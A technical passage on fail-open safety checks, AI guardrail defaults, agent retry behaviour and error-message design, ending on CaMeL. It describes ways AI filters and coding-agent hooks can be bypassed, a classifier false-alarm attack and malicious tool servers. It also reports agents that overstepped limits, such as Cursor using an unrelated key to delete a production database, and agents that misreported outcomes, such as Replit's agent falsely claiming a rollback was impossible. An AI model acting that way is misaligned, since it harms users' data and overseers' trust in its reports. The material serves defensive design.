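An invalid score can also hide a failed check. Gray Swan's guardrail Cygnal scores each conversation from 0 to 1, and the LiteLLM gateway flags scores at or above a threshold such as 0.5. Many programs produce the special value NaN ("not a number") when a calculation has no defined result. A simple comparison would not flag NaN, because NaN is never at or above a threshold. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway treats NaN, missing scores and scores outside the range as failed checks.

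A timeout can look like "no problem found" when a program uses the same value for both. NeuralTrust publishes code that connects its guardrail to LiteLLM. If the guardrail is unreachable and the operator has chosen to fail open, the code returns the status "allow" with an empty list of findings. The code logs a warning, but the result doesn't show that the inspection never happened. The program that receives the result would need a separate status, such as "not checked", to distinguish a missed inspection from one that found nothing.

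### Why browsers ignored unanswered revocation checks

Web browsers have the best-documented history of a check that failed open. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which ties its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the certificate authority (CA) that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires, but browsers must then learn of the revocation. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardised in 1999, lets a browser ask the CA's server whether a certificate is still valid.

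Browsers generally accepted the certificate if the OCSP server did not answer, a policy called soft-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explained why in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014). OCSP servers were sometimes unreachable by chance. Hotel networks often required guests to log in on an encrypted page while blocking access to the OCSP server, so a strict browser could not have opened the login page. If all browsers had insisted on an answer, an attacker could have taken down many websites at once by overloading one CA's OCSP server.

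Langley nonetheless considered soft-fail useless. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic to the website, and an attacker who can do that can usually also block the browser's query to the CA, so the browser accepts the certificate. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared the check to a seat belt that works 99% of the time but snaps in a crash. A successful check also took a median of about 300 milliseconds and told the CA which website the user was visiting.

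An attacker close to the website's server might not be able to block the victim's query to the certificate authority (CA) about whether a certificate has been revoked. Langley argued that the check would achieve little even then, because a CA's earlier answer stays valid for days and someone who controls a site can obtain new certificates for it.

He did see a use for soft-fail in checking signed programs. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling their network. To block the revocation check, the attacker would also have to gain control of the network, which is much harder than sending an email. So the value of a check that fails open depends on whether the attack itself lets the attacker block the check.

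Not everyone accepted that browsers had to choose soft-fail. Firefox had an option to reject certificates when a revocation check got no answer, and GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reported using it without any problems. The strict setting was therefore workable for some people, but this is weaker evidence of what would have happened if every browser had used it, since attackers had little reason to overload OCSP servers while most browsers ignored missing answers. According to ImperialViolet (2014), GRC also defended soft-fail, arguing that a user might have downloaded a list of revoked certificates before an attack began. This could protect users, but it depended on luck until browser makers later made it systematic.

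### What replaced the online check

In 2012, Chrome disabled most online checks for revoked certificates. It began receiving lists of important revocations through its regular updates instead, so it had the information before it encountered a revoked certificate. Attackers can still block the updates, but they must do so continuously from the time of the revocation, whereas they need to block an online check only during the attack.

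Chrome's lists leave out most revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that recent lists include about 35,000 of four million, or roughly 1%. Firefox's own system, CRLite, stores a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It updates the record every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day on average. Mozilla enabled it for all desktop users in Firefox 137.

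Another proposal, Must-Staple, was a certificate marker that let websites choose to fail closed. A site that used it had to supply a recent OCSP answer itself, and the browser would refuse the connection if the site did not. Firefox supported the marker, but Chrome and Safari did not. Ristić (2025) suggests in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that one reason was that popular web servers did not support supplying these answers well.

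On 6 August 2025, Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, turned off its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, so the weakness of soft-fail was not the only argument against OCSP. Google Trust Services postponed the same step to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

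Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last only 160 hours (*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*), so a stolen key is useful for less than a week even if no browser learns of the theft. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, because the certificate soon becomes invalid unless the CA renews it, whereas a conventional certificate stays valid unless the CA revokes it. Short-lived certificates also make a website depend on its renewal system, and Let's Encrypt has kept them optional because many operators aren't ready for that.

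### What AI filters do by default

A language model's content filter is often a separate service, and it can be unavailable while the model is working normally. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the Azure OpenAI filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response has the success status code 200 and contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that reads only the status code and the generated text will miss this error. An application that checks for the error object can withhold the text before the user sees it, or refuse a tool call in it. Microsoft recommends this check.

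Guardrails that connect to LiteLLM have different defaults for handling errors, although an operator configures them all in the same file. LiteLLM's general interface fails closed by default, as do PromptGuard and the guardrails described in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* and *Vigil Guard*. Cygnal fails open by default, so its strict rules about unusable scores do not stop a request, but they do ensure that the log records a failed check instead of a clean result.

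Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, has two settings with opposite defaults. By default, LiteLLM blocks a request if it cannot reach Fiddler's service, but allows it if the service responds without finishing one of its internal checks. Fiddler's sample configuration sets both to block, so operators who copy it are safer than those who write a shorter one that leaves the second setting at its default.

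Permission checks in coding agents can fail open too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a user's script, called a hook, before a tool call. The hook reports its decision through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, code 2 blocks the call, while any other error code only produces a message and lets execution continue. A Python script normally returns 1 when it crashes, so a hook written to stop dangerous commands will not stop them if it crashes. Crosley warns users about this in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*.

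The consequences depend on what other checks the tool call must pass. Anthropic explains that a hook that ends without a decision does not approve the call, which still goes through the normal permission rules. The same is probably true of a hook that crashes. If those rules require the user's consent, the crash matters little, but a user who has allowed all commands and relies on the hook has no other protection. According to the unofficial guide at claude.nagdy.me, newer versions have an `onFailure` setting that can make a failed hook block the action.

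| Check | Default when the check fails | How to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Allows, with an error object in the response | The application can withhold the response |
| LiteLLM's general interface | Blocks | `unreachable_fallback`, `fail_on_error` |
| Prisma AIRS | Blocks | `fallback_on_error`, except for configuration errors |
| Vigil Guard | Blocks | `unreachable_fallback` |
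| PromptGuard | Blocks | `block_on_error` |
| Cygnal | Allows and logs the failure | `fail_open` |
| Fiddler, service unreachable | Blocks | `unreachable_fallback` |
| Fiddler, internal check fails | Allows | `failure_mode` |
| Claude Code hook | Allows on most events | `onFailure` |

An operator who replaces one guardrail with another can therefore accidentally switch from failing closed to failing open. Leaving a setting out of the configuration file is risky for the same reason.

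### One million calls a day

Suppose an AI service makes one million tool calls a day and its security check returns an error on 0.1% of them. If the service fails open, 1,000 calls a day run unchecked. If it fails closed, it refuses 1,000 calls a day, nearly all of them legitimate.

Failing open may be the better choice if the check fails at random and few calls are harmful. Suppose 100 of the million daily calls are harmful. On average, one harmful call would go unchecked every ten days. Failing closed would prevent that call but also refuse about 10,000 legitimate ones over the same period. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful call did at least about 10,000 times as much damage as a refusal.

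This calculation assumes that failures have nothing to do with who is calling. Now suppose that the people behind the 100 harmful calls can make the check fail whenever they need it to. All 100 calls go unchecked every day, a thousand times as many as before. The relevant number is the failure rate among harmful calls, which has risen from 0.1% to 100%. The overall failure rate barely moves:

```
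(1,000 + 100) / 1,000,000 = 0.11%
```

An operator who watches only the average would probably not notice. About one in eleven unchecked calls is now harmful, so failing closed is worthwhile if a harmful call does more than about ten times as much damage as a refusal.

Browsers' OCSP check for revoked certificates usually worked, but an attacker could choose when it failed. The operator of an AI filter should ask whether callers can similarly influence the filter's workload or the data it parses. If they can, the failure rate measured under normal conditions is a poor measure of safety.

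### The case against always failing closed

Failures tend to cluster. At a steady million calls a day, 1,000 failures could all result from one 86-second outage, during which a service that fails closed refuses every call. Even scattered failures add up for an agent that makes many calls per task. If a task needs 20 checked calls and each check fails independently 0.1% of the time, about 2% of tasks hit at least one refusal (1 − 0.999²⁰). Operators who see legitimate tasks fail this way may switch the check off, which is worse than a check that occasionally fails open.

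Failing closed also gives attackers a new target. Langley's concern about overloaded OCSP servers applies to any guardrail that many applications share, because an attacker who disables the guardrail stops all of those applications. The invalid schemas that crashed vLLM had a similar effect, since a failed check on one caller's request stopped the service for everyone.

An attacker can achieve the same result by triggering false alarms, without making the check fail. For example, if a website locks an account after several wrong passwords, a stranger can lock out the owner. Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao studied a similar attack on language models in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024). They found that adding about 30 characters of harmless-looking text to users' requests could make the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of them.

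In this scenario, the attacker first has to alter the prompt template in the victim's software, and someone with that much access could often do worse things than cause refusals. The risk may be greater for agents because they run the same kind of filter on web pages and tool results, which outsiders can write. Text that triggers a false alarm may also remain in the conversation and block every later request. Removing only the rejected tool result would limit the damage without weakening the filter.

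LiteLLM advises operators to let requests proceed after any guardrail error only if availability matters more to them than security, and never if the guardrail is a hard security boundary. This is sensible, but one application usually contains some operations where availability matters more and others where security does. An airline has no strong reason to refuse a flight search because a filter for rude language is down, since the traveller loses little without the filter. Issuing a refund, deleting a booking, running a command or sending a passport number to an outside address should wait until the check works, because an attacker can gain a lot from a single unchecked call.

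Whether someone can undo the operation matters too. LiteLLM logs every bypass at its highest severity level, with the call's identifier, so an operator can inspect the unchecked calls afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed recording breaches instead of preventing them, but doubted that a computer system could guarantee that breaches would be discovered. With a reliable log, an airline could let an agent hold a seat without a check and cancel the hold an hour later, but it could not recall a passport number that had already left the system.

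For some operations, the host can take a middle course when the remote check returns an error. It can ask the user to approve the call or apply a simpler rule stored on its own machine, much as Firefox consults its local record of revoked certificates. A booking agent could then keep looking up fares but hold back payments until the check works again.

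## Retries and recovery after a failed call

Most errors that an agent receives are genuine, not faked by attackers. But an agent can still do damage by responding badly to a genuine error, for example by paying for a ticket twice or deleting data it was supposed to repair.

### Choosing what to do after an error

After a failed call, an agent can correct the call, repeat it, use another tool, ask the user, stop, or continue as if the call had worked. The right choice depends on why the call failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of error. A transient error, such as an overloaded service, should clear up by itself, so the agent can repeat the call. A fixable error includes a message identifying the value the agent has to change. After an unrecoverable error, such as a missing permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. An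 ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response, because the file may be somewhere else or may never have existed.

| Response | Safe if | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the call | The agent knows the right value. | It invents a value that passes validation. |
| Repeat the call | The operation is idempotent, or the first attempt certainly had no effect. | The operation happens twice. |
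| Use another tool | The other tool needs no further permissions. | The agent gets around a restriction. |
| Ask the user | The user can find out what the agent cannot. | The user approves something without understanding it. |
| Stop | No operation is half finished. | A seat stays reserved but unpaid. |
| Continue | Later steps do not need the missing result. | Later steps rely on something that does not exist. |

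Two reported accidents show the dangers of using another tool after a call fails and of continuing despite the failure. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor encountered a credential mismatch while working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it searched unrelated files, found a far more powerful access key and deleted the company's production database. In July 2025, according to AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder and then moved a user's files as if the folder existed, overwriting all but one of them. Both accounts come from the people affected.

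### Mistakes inserted into recorded runs

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, measured how well models recover from a faulty tool call. They took recorded runs that had led to a correct result, cut them off partway and added a faulty call along with the response it produced. Nine models then had to continue from that point. The 200 test cases covered four kinds of fault:

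- Wrong tool: a call to a random tool that had nothing to do with the task.
- Empty parameters: a call to the right tool without any values.
- Wrong parameter name: a name changed to a similar but incorrect one.
- Wrong value: a randomly altered value.

The table shows by how many percentage points each fault lowered the share of tasks that a model completed.

| Model | Wrong tool | Empty parameters | Wrong name | Wrong value |
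|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 7.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

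The larger model in each family always recovered better, but the difference was small for wrong values. Xiong and colleagues think this is because wrong values test a model's reasoning, which improves less with size than its ability to follow a format. A simpler reason may be that a tool normally rejects a missing parameter or an unknown name, so the model reads an error, whereas a request with the wrong city can return an ordinary forecast and no error.

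Xiong and colleagues write that most of the parameter faults lowered completion by more than 12 percentage points, but their own figures for nine models, all now old, show this in only 8 of 27 cases. Even in the worst case, InternLM2.5 7B with a wrong value, the model still finished about two thirds as many tasks as before (46.0%, down from 69.3%).

### Recovery in newer models

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking. Each run had at most one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value in an otherwise normal result. A run with a fault counted as recovered if it left the service in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

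This measure is noisy, because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 59.6% after a timeout and 59.2% after a renamed parameter, so these faults did little measurable harm. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%.

Smaller open models may retry too rarely after a transient error. Woo and colleagues tested how six such models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, responded to one. Five repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

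### When a timeout hides the outcome

Suppose the booking server asks a payment provider to charge a traveller €300 and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request, the provider may still be processing it, or the provider may have charged the card and the network lost the answer. The booking server sees the same timeout in all three cases, but the traveller pays different amounts depending on what it does next:

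| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network lost it. | €300 | €300 | €0 |
| The provider is still processing it. | €600 | €300 | €300 |
| The provider charged the card. | €600 | €300 | €300 |

The key in the table is an idempotency key, an identifier that tells the provider which requests belong to the same operation:

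```json
{
  "amount": 300,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "idempotencyKey": "ticket-payment-8814"
}
```

The provider stores the key with the outcome of the first request. If another request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored outcome and doesn't charge the card again. The booking server has to include the key in its first attempt, because the provider can't use the key to match a retry to an earlier request that didn't include it. An MCP request ID can't serve as the key, because a client must give a repeated request a new ID.

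Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, state when a retry after a timeout is justified:

```
the original key still protects the operation
OR
in every case that fits the evidence, the first attempt
has ended without any effect
```

A retry that breaks this rule may still turn out well if the network lost the first request, so Liu and colleagues score the decision separately from its outcome. They gave three GPT-5.6 models a valid key and, in most tests, showed them a second, invalid one. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, always used the valid key. The third, Luna, used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled an "alternative key string" in the prompt, but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled a "candidate recovery key". These tests covered only four tasks, but a real agent might well find an unrelated key with a misleading label in a log.

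### Why checking first is not always enough

An agent without an idempotency key could check the provider's list of payments and pay again only if the first payment is missing. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no policy based only on such checks can always work.

Suppose the agent checks the list for five minutes, finds nothing and pays again. It has to pay again at some point, or the traveller would never get a ticket when the network has lost the first request. But if the first request is merely slow and goes through after six minutes, the agent sees the same empty list for the first five minutes and pays again, so the traveller pays twice. Waiting longer helps only if the provider guarantees a maximum processing time. If that time is 90 seconds and the list is up to two minutes out of date, the agent can safely decide after 210 seconds.

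Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other work. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost in a timeout, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%. In 123 runs, an agent waited at least a minute before repeating a slow request, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the service's list to update, without knowing when the original request would finish.

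Li then added an optional idempotency key to every action that was unsafe to repeat. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action, averaged over four models.

| Fault | Few actions accept a key | All such actions accept a key |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, although the action succeeded | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, although the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout, with the request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
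| Timeout, with half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% |
| Service received the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The last fault produces no error, so only a key sent in advance can prevent the duplicate. For requests still in progress, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key at first or made up a new one for the retry.

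These results probably overstate how careful agents are, because each task included the instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates became more common, especially among the weaker models.

### How retries multiply

Software often retries in several layers, and each layer may retry regardless of the others. Suppose the web library in the booking server tries every payment up to three times, and the MCP client and the agent do the same for every tool call and every step, respectively. If all attempts fail, the payment provider receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one ticket. Without an idempotency key, the traveller would pay €8,100 if the provider executed every request and only the responses were lost.

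Programmers can easily underestimate how many requests retries produce. Three retries mean four attempts, so three nested layers that each retry three times can make up to 4³ = 64 requests. Google's Agent Development Kit, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, and LangChain also offers retry software, as Woo and colleagues report.

Retries add little load as long as failures are rare and independent. If one request in ten fails, the provider receives about 1.11 requests per payment on average. But in an outage, every payment triggers all 27 requests, so the load multiplies when the service is least able to handle it. Longer pauses between attempts spread the load but do not reduce the number of requests.

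Keeping retries in a single layer would reduce the 27 requests to three. If that layer is a web library, it can retry quickly and with little overhead, but it can't determine whether an operation is safe to repeat, and it doesn't report the first failure to the model. In Li's experiments, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs, but automatic retries below the model lowered that share to 50% because the software repeated actions before the model could check them.

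Models also call a failing tool again without being told to. In Kraishan's tests, they called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault. They used identical arguments in fewer than 2% of cases. Some of these calls were presumably sensible corrections, but a safeguard that detects only identical calls would miss nearly all the others.

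### Tool servers that prolong a task

A malicious tool server can run up an agent's costs by making it keep working or retrying unnecessarily. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built servers that kept reporting unfinished work or requesting a corrected call, and returned the right answer only after a long exchange. The user still received a correct result, but the model had written far more text than necessary, which adds to the bill because companies usually pay for a model by the token.

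Across six models, the attack made the average output 66 to 658 times longer. In one set of tests, Llama 3.3 70B went from 260 tokens per request to 81,830. At $10 per million tokens, the cost of a request would rise from about a quarter of a cent to 82 cents. In 96.2% of these cases, the attack prolonged the exchange and still led to a correct answer, compared with 98.1% correct answers with the honest server, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

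The factor of 658 comes from Mistral Large, which wrote 87 tokens without the attack and 57,255 with it, so it partly reflects how little text the task normally required. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool. An agent in a commercial product may have stricter limits.

An operator needs to limit the total number of tokens for the whole task, because a limit on the length of each response does not stop the attack. If a model may write *M* tokens per response and the server gets it to respond *n* times, the total can reach *n* × *M*.

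### Failures without an error message

A silent failure is a call that appears to succeed but returns a wrong, empty or incomplete result. Kraishan's tests simulated this by, for example, changing a number by 20% to 60% or removing an item from a list. Models treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of these cases, compared with 91.3% when the tool returned an explicit error. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms.

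Versions of the models that reason before answering noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, but changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. Kraishan also told two versions of Claude to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but their detection rate for silent failures hardly changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Another model judged detection from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counted as having missed it.

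An empty result is especially easy to misread. An empty list of flights may mean that no flights exist, that the search used the wrong date format, or that the airline's database did not respond. The model can't tell these cases apart unless the tool reports whether it completed the search.

A model may also report an uncertain outcome to the user as definite. In 90% of Li's runs that produced a duplicate, agents declared the task completed, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain. Many of the agents had no evidence of the duplicate, so these reports were not necessarily lies. But a traveller who reads "your ticket is booked" has no reason to look for a second charge.

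### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had told it to make no changes without his permission. Much of what the press reported about the cause came from the agent itself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable (SFist, 2025). According to The Stack, he also said that Replit had backups that users could restore with one click and had begun separating development and production databases.

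Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries". In Analytics India Magazine's version of the agent's account, it saw an empty database and assumed its change would be safe. If this is accurate, the agent misread a silent failure, because an empty result doesn't prove that a database is empty. Masad does not confirm this explanation in the statements these outlets quote. When a model explains an earlier action, it generates a plausible account rather than a record of what caused the action.

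The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He later posted that the rollback had worked, according to LatestLY. The Stack considered the affair overblown, partly because Lemkin had accepted the model's statement about the rollback. Still, a user who believed that statement could have spent days rebuilding data that was easy to restore.

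### What the remedies cost

Retry limits are easy to add and stop endless loops, such as the LangChain agent's 249 repeated calls. They do little to prevent duplicate actions, because a single retry can charge a card twice. A strict limit also ends legitimate tasks. Kraishan stopped every run after 15 tool calls, and 23.2% of fault-free runs reached that limit. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gave agents explicit budgets for steps, calls and retries. Methods that used the tools' schemas recovered better from some faults, but overall success remained limited.

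Marking errors as retryable or final tells the model whether a retry could work, which it would otherwise have to guess. Woo and colleagues built software that recognises the type of error and adds a note with the appropriate next step. On explicit errors in the benchmark ToolMaze, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which include silent failures.

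The drawback is that someone has to label the errors correctly. Woo and colleagues' software infers the type of error from its text and any error flags, but it did worse than a client that knew the exact fault. Labeling a timed-out payment as retryable could cause a second charge, and a malicious server can give its errors any label.

Rollback can repair damage, but it needs backups that the agent can't delete. PocketOS lost backups stored at the same level as its database. Restoring an old copy also discards any legitimate changes made since. A company can't recall an email or fully undo a payment, so Li counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it.

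Handing over to a person works well if that person can find out what happened. In Li's simulation, an operator with access to the true records answered after 15 minutes. When a fault occurred and the service offered no way to check whether the action had succeeded, the six strongest models consulted the operator in 87% of runs and caused duplicate actions in 13%. When they could check, they caused duplicates in about 30%, because they relied on lists that did not yet show the action. A real operator may not have such complete records, and a cheap fare may expire during the wait.

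Remedies can also interfere with each other. Li tested a setup in which the model was told that software would check every action before repeating it. With this assurance, GPT-6 Sol consulted the operator in 3% of runs with slow requests, down from 12%. The software could not detect requests still in progress either, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

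## Designing and testing safer error paths

A safer server produces separate error messages for remote callers, operators and models, because no single message can suit all three. The remote caller's message should reveal little, the operator's should be detailed, and the model's should contain just enough information for it to correct its call.

### One booking error as three messages

Suppose a model again asks the booking server for a flight on 12/12/2024, a date that has passed. The server's code raises an exception whose text includes a file path and the traveller's customer number. The server can turn this exception into three outputs:

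| Reader | Output |
|---|---|
| Caller | Code `DATE_IN_PAST`, reference `7K2M9Q` |
| Operator's log | Reference, time, account, complete call, exception and stack trace |
| Model | `departureDate must be 08/08/2025 or later.` |

The reference lets support staff find the log entry. The reference should be random, since consecutive numbers would reveal how many errors the server produces. The log needs access controls because it holds everything the other two outputs omit. It should also store the caller's text in a separate field, so that an agent reading the log can treat that text as untrusted.

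The model's sentence comes from a fixed template with one gap that accepts only a date. The server's clock supplies that date, so neither the caller nor the airline can add text to the sentence.

In MCP, the client receives the error code and the message written for the model in the same result, so a hostile client can read both. The message must therefore leave out anything the caller isn't allowed to know. Those details can go only in the log, which is private.

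Model Context Protocol lets a server mark each part of a result with its intended audience, such as the user. A host could then show the traveller the reference number without passing it to the model. But the mark is only metadata, so a server can't rely on it to keep secret data out of the model's input.

### An existing format for web errors

Programmers who want a structured error don't have to invent one. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal (2023), in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, define a format for errors from web services, also known as RFC 9457. The rejected booking might look like this:

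```json
{
  "type": "https://air.example/problems/date-in-past",
  "title": "The departure date has passed.",
  "status": 422,
  "instance": "/errors/7K2M9Q",
  "errors": [
    { "pointer": "#/departureDate",
      "detail": "must be 08/08/2025 or later" }
  ]
}
```

The `type` identifies the kind of problem, and software should base its decisions on it. The `title` summarises that kind of problem and should stay the same each time, apart from translation. The `instance` identifies this particular failure and may be meaningful only to the server. The `errors` field is an extension, which the service's designer adds. The standard also has a top-level `detail` field that explains the particular failure. It should help the client correct the request, not help a programmer debug the server.

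Nottingham and colleagues warn designers to check for sensitive information both when they define a problem type and when the server generates an error. The format can't enforce this because `detail` is free text, so a programmer can still fill it with `str(e)`.

Some of the standard's rules also assume ordinary software reads the error. A client must ignore extensions it does not recognise, but a language model that receives the raw JSON reads all of them. A host should therefore copy only known fields into the model's input. Clients also should not open the `type` address automatically, but an agent with a web browser might well do so.

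In one example from the standard, a shop refuses a purchase because the customer lacks credit, and its error lists accounts that the customer could top up. The client might respond by transferring money. In ordinary software, a programmer has decided in advance whether to allow that transfer, but an agent may decide after reading the error. An attacker could send a false error in the same format to request a payment.

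MCP has its own error format, but an MCP server can benefit from RFC 9457 when it calls an airline's web service. The server can look up the `type` field from the airline's error response in a list of known problems and choose its own message template, without forwarding any of the airline's text.

### Filters compared with fixed templates

A filter removes known secrets from the raw message, while a template adds only approved values to approved text. The table compares vLLM's filter for memory addresses with a set of fixed templates.

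| Situation | Filter for addresses | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|
| The exception contains a memory address. | Removes it if the format matches | Leave it out |
| The exception contains a password or file path. | Lets it through | Leave it out |
| The exception quotes an attacker's instruction. | Lets it through | Leave it out, unless a gap accepts free text |
| The choice of message reveals which check failed. | Still reveals it | Still reveal it |
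| Nobody anticipated the failure. | Keeps most of the detail | Give only a general message |
| A new route does not use the safeguard. | Leaks | Leaks |

A broader filter catches more secrets but also removes more useful text. For example, the broader pattern that OSV records for vLLM could delete an order reference that a customer needs if the server writes those references in hexadecimal.

The main risk in an error template is the value inserted into it. "No flight to {city}" is safe if the server picks the city from its own list, but not if it copies text from the caller or an outside service. Dates, whole numbers and entries from a fixed list leave an attacker little room to insert an instruction. Templates can still leak information. If callers can distinguish 20 templates, each error may reveal up to log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, plus whatever the inserted values reveal. A server should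 merge templates whose difference would disclose something private, such as "no such booking" and "not your booking".

Templates and filters protect only the routes that use them, as vLLM's incomplete fix showed. A filter is still useful as a second layer behind templates because it may catch an address that a programmer included by mistake.

### What MCP software returns by default

When a tool raises an unexpected exception, the Python SDK hides the details from the model by default, but the TypeScript SDK does not. An MCP server built with the TypeScript SDK can also leak details through the resources (such as documents) and prompts (prepared instructions) it offers. If the code behind one of these raises an ordinary exception, the SDK sends a protocol error with the code -32603 and the exception's message. The remote client sees this message, but the model normally doesn't.

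Model Context Protocol's TypeScript documentation on errors describes no setting that hides these messages. It does say that returning an error explicitly gives the programmer control over the text. A server's author can therefore catch exceptions before the SDK does. In simplified form:

```ts
function addTool(server, name, config, handler) {
  server.registerTool(name, config, async (args) => {
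    try {
      return await handler(args);
    } catch (e) {
      if (e instanceof UrlElicitationRequiredError) throw e;
      const ref = crypto.randomUUID();
      log.error(ref, name, e);
      return {
        isError: true,
        content: [{ type: 'text',
                    text: `The tool failed. Reference: ${ref}` }]
      };
    }
  });
}
```

The code passes on one kind of exception because the SDK uses it to ask the host to open a web page, such as a login page. It replaces every other exception with a fixed sentence containing a random reference. For failures the programmer expects, the handler returns its own template, and this code does not run.

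The wrapper protects only tools registered with `addTool`. An automated check could reject any code that calls `registerTool` outside the wrapper. Resources and prompts need similar wrappers that raise a protocol error with a fixed message.

### Limiting what an error can make a model do

Templates make honest servers safer, but a malicious server can send any text. The host therefore has to limit what a model can do after reading an error.

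At a minimum, an error should not give the model new permissions. If the model needed approval to email a passport number before the booking failed, it should need the same approval afterwards. A host can also apply a stricter rule: after an error from `book_flight`, it could let the model correct that call or use read-only tools from the same server, and ask the user before allowing anything else. This rule would have interrupted the false-error attack on the calculator, because that attack required the model to read a private file with another server's tool. Unlike the filter tested in MCP Security Bench, the rule does not depend on judging the text.

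Some legitimate recoveries would also need approval, such as when the model has to use another server to read the correct date from a traveller's calendar. A host could let the user approve such combinations of servers in advance, but each approved combination gives an attacker another route.

The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. A user who sees a private key in a calculator's input would probably refuse the call. But a passport number in a booking tool's input looks normal, so this safeguard works best when the leaked data do not fit the task.

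### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which limits an agent's actions more systematically. CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). His design divides the work between a planning model, which reads the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools.

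This division alone does not stop an attacker from changing the data that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent then follows the planning model's correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Its planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to book the flight that a colleague proposed by email, the program might look like this:

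```python
email = get_last_email("Ana")
date = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the proposed departure date", email,
    output_schema=Date)
book_flight(departureDate=date)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. The value `date` comes from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy that limits which data the tool may receive. A policy might permit an untrusted date for a booking but require the user's approval for an untrusted email address.

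### Errors in CaMeL and the bit that remains

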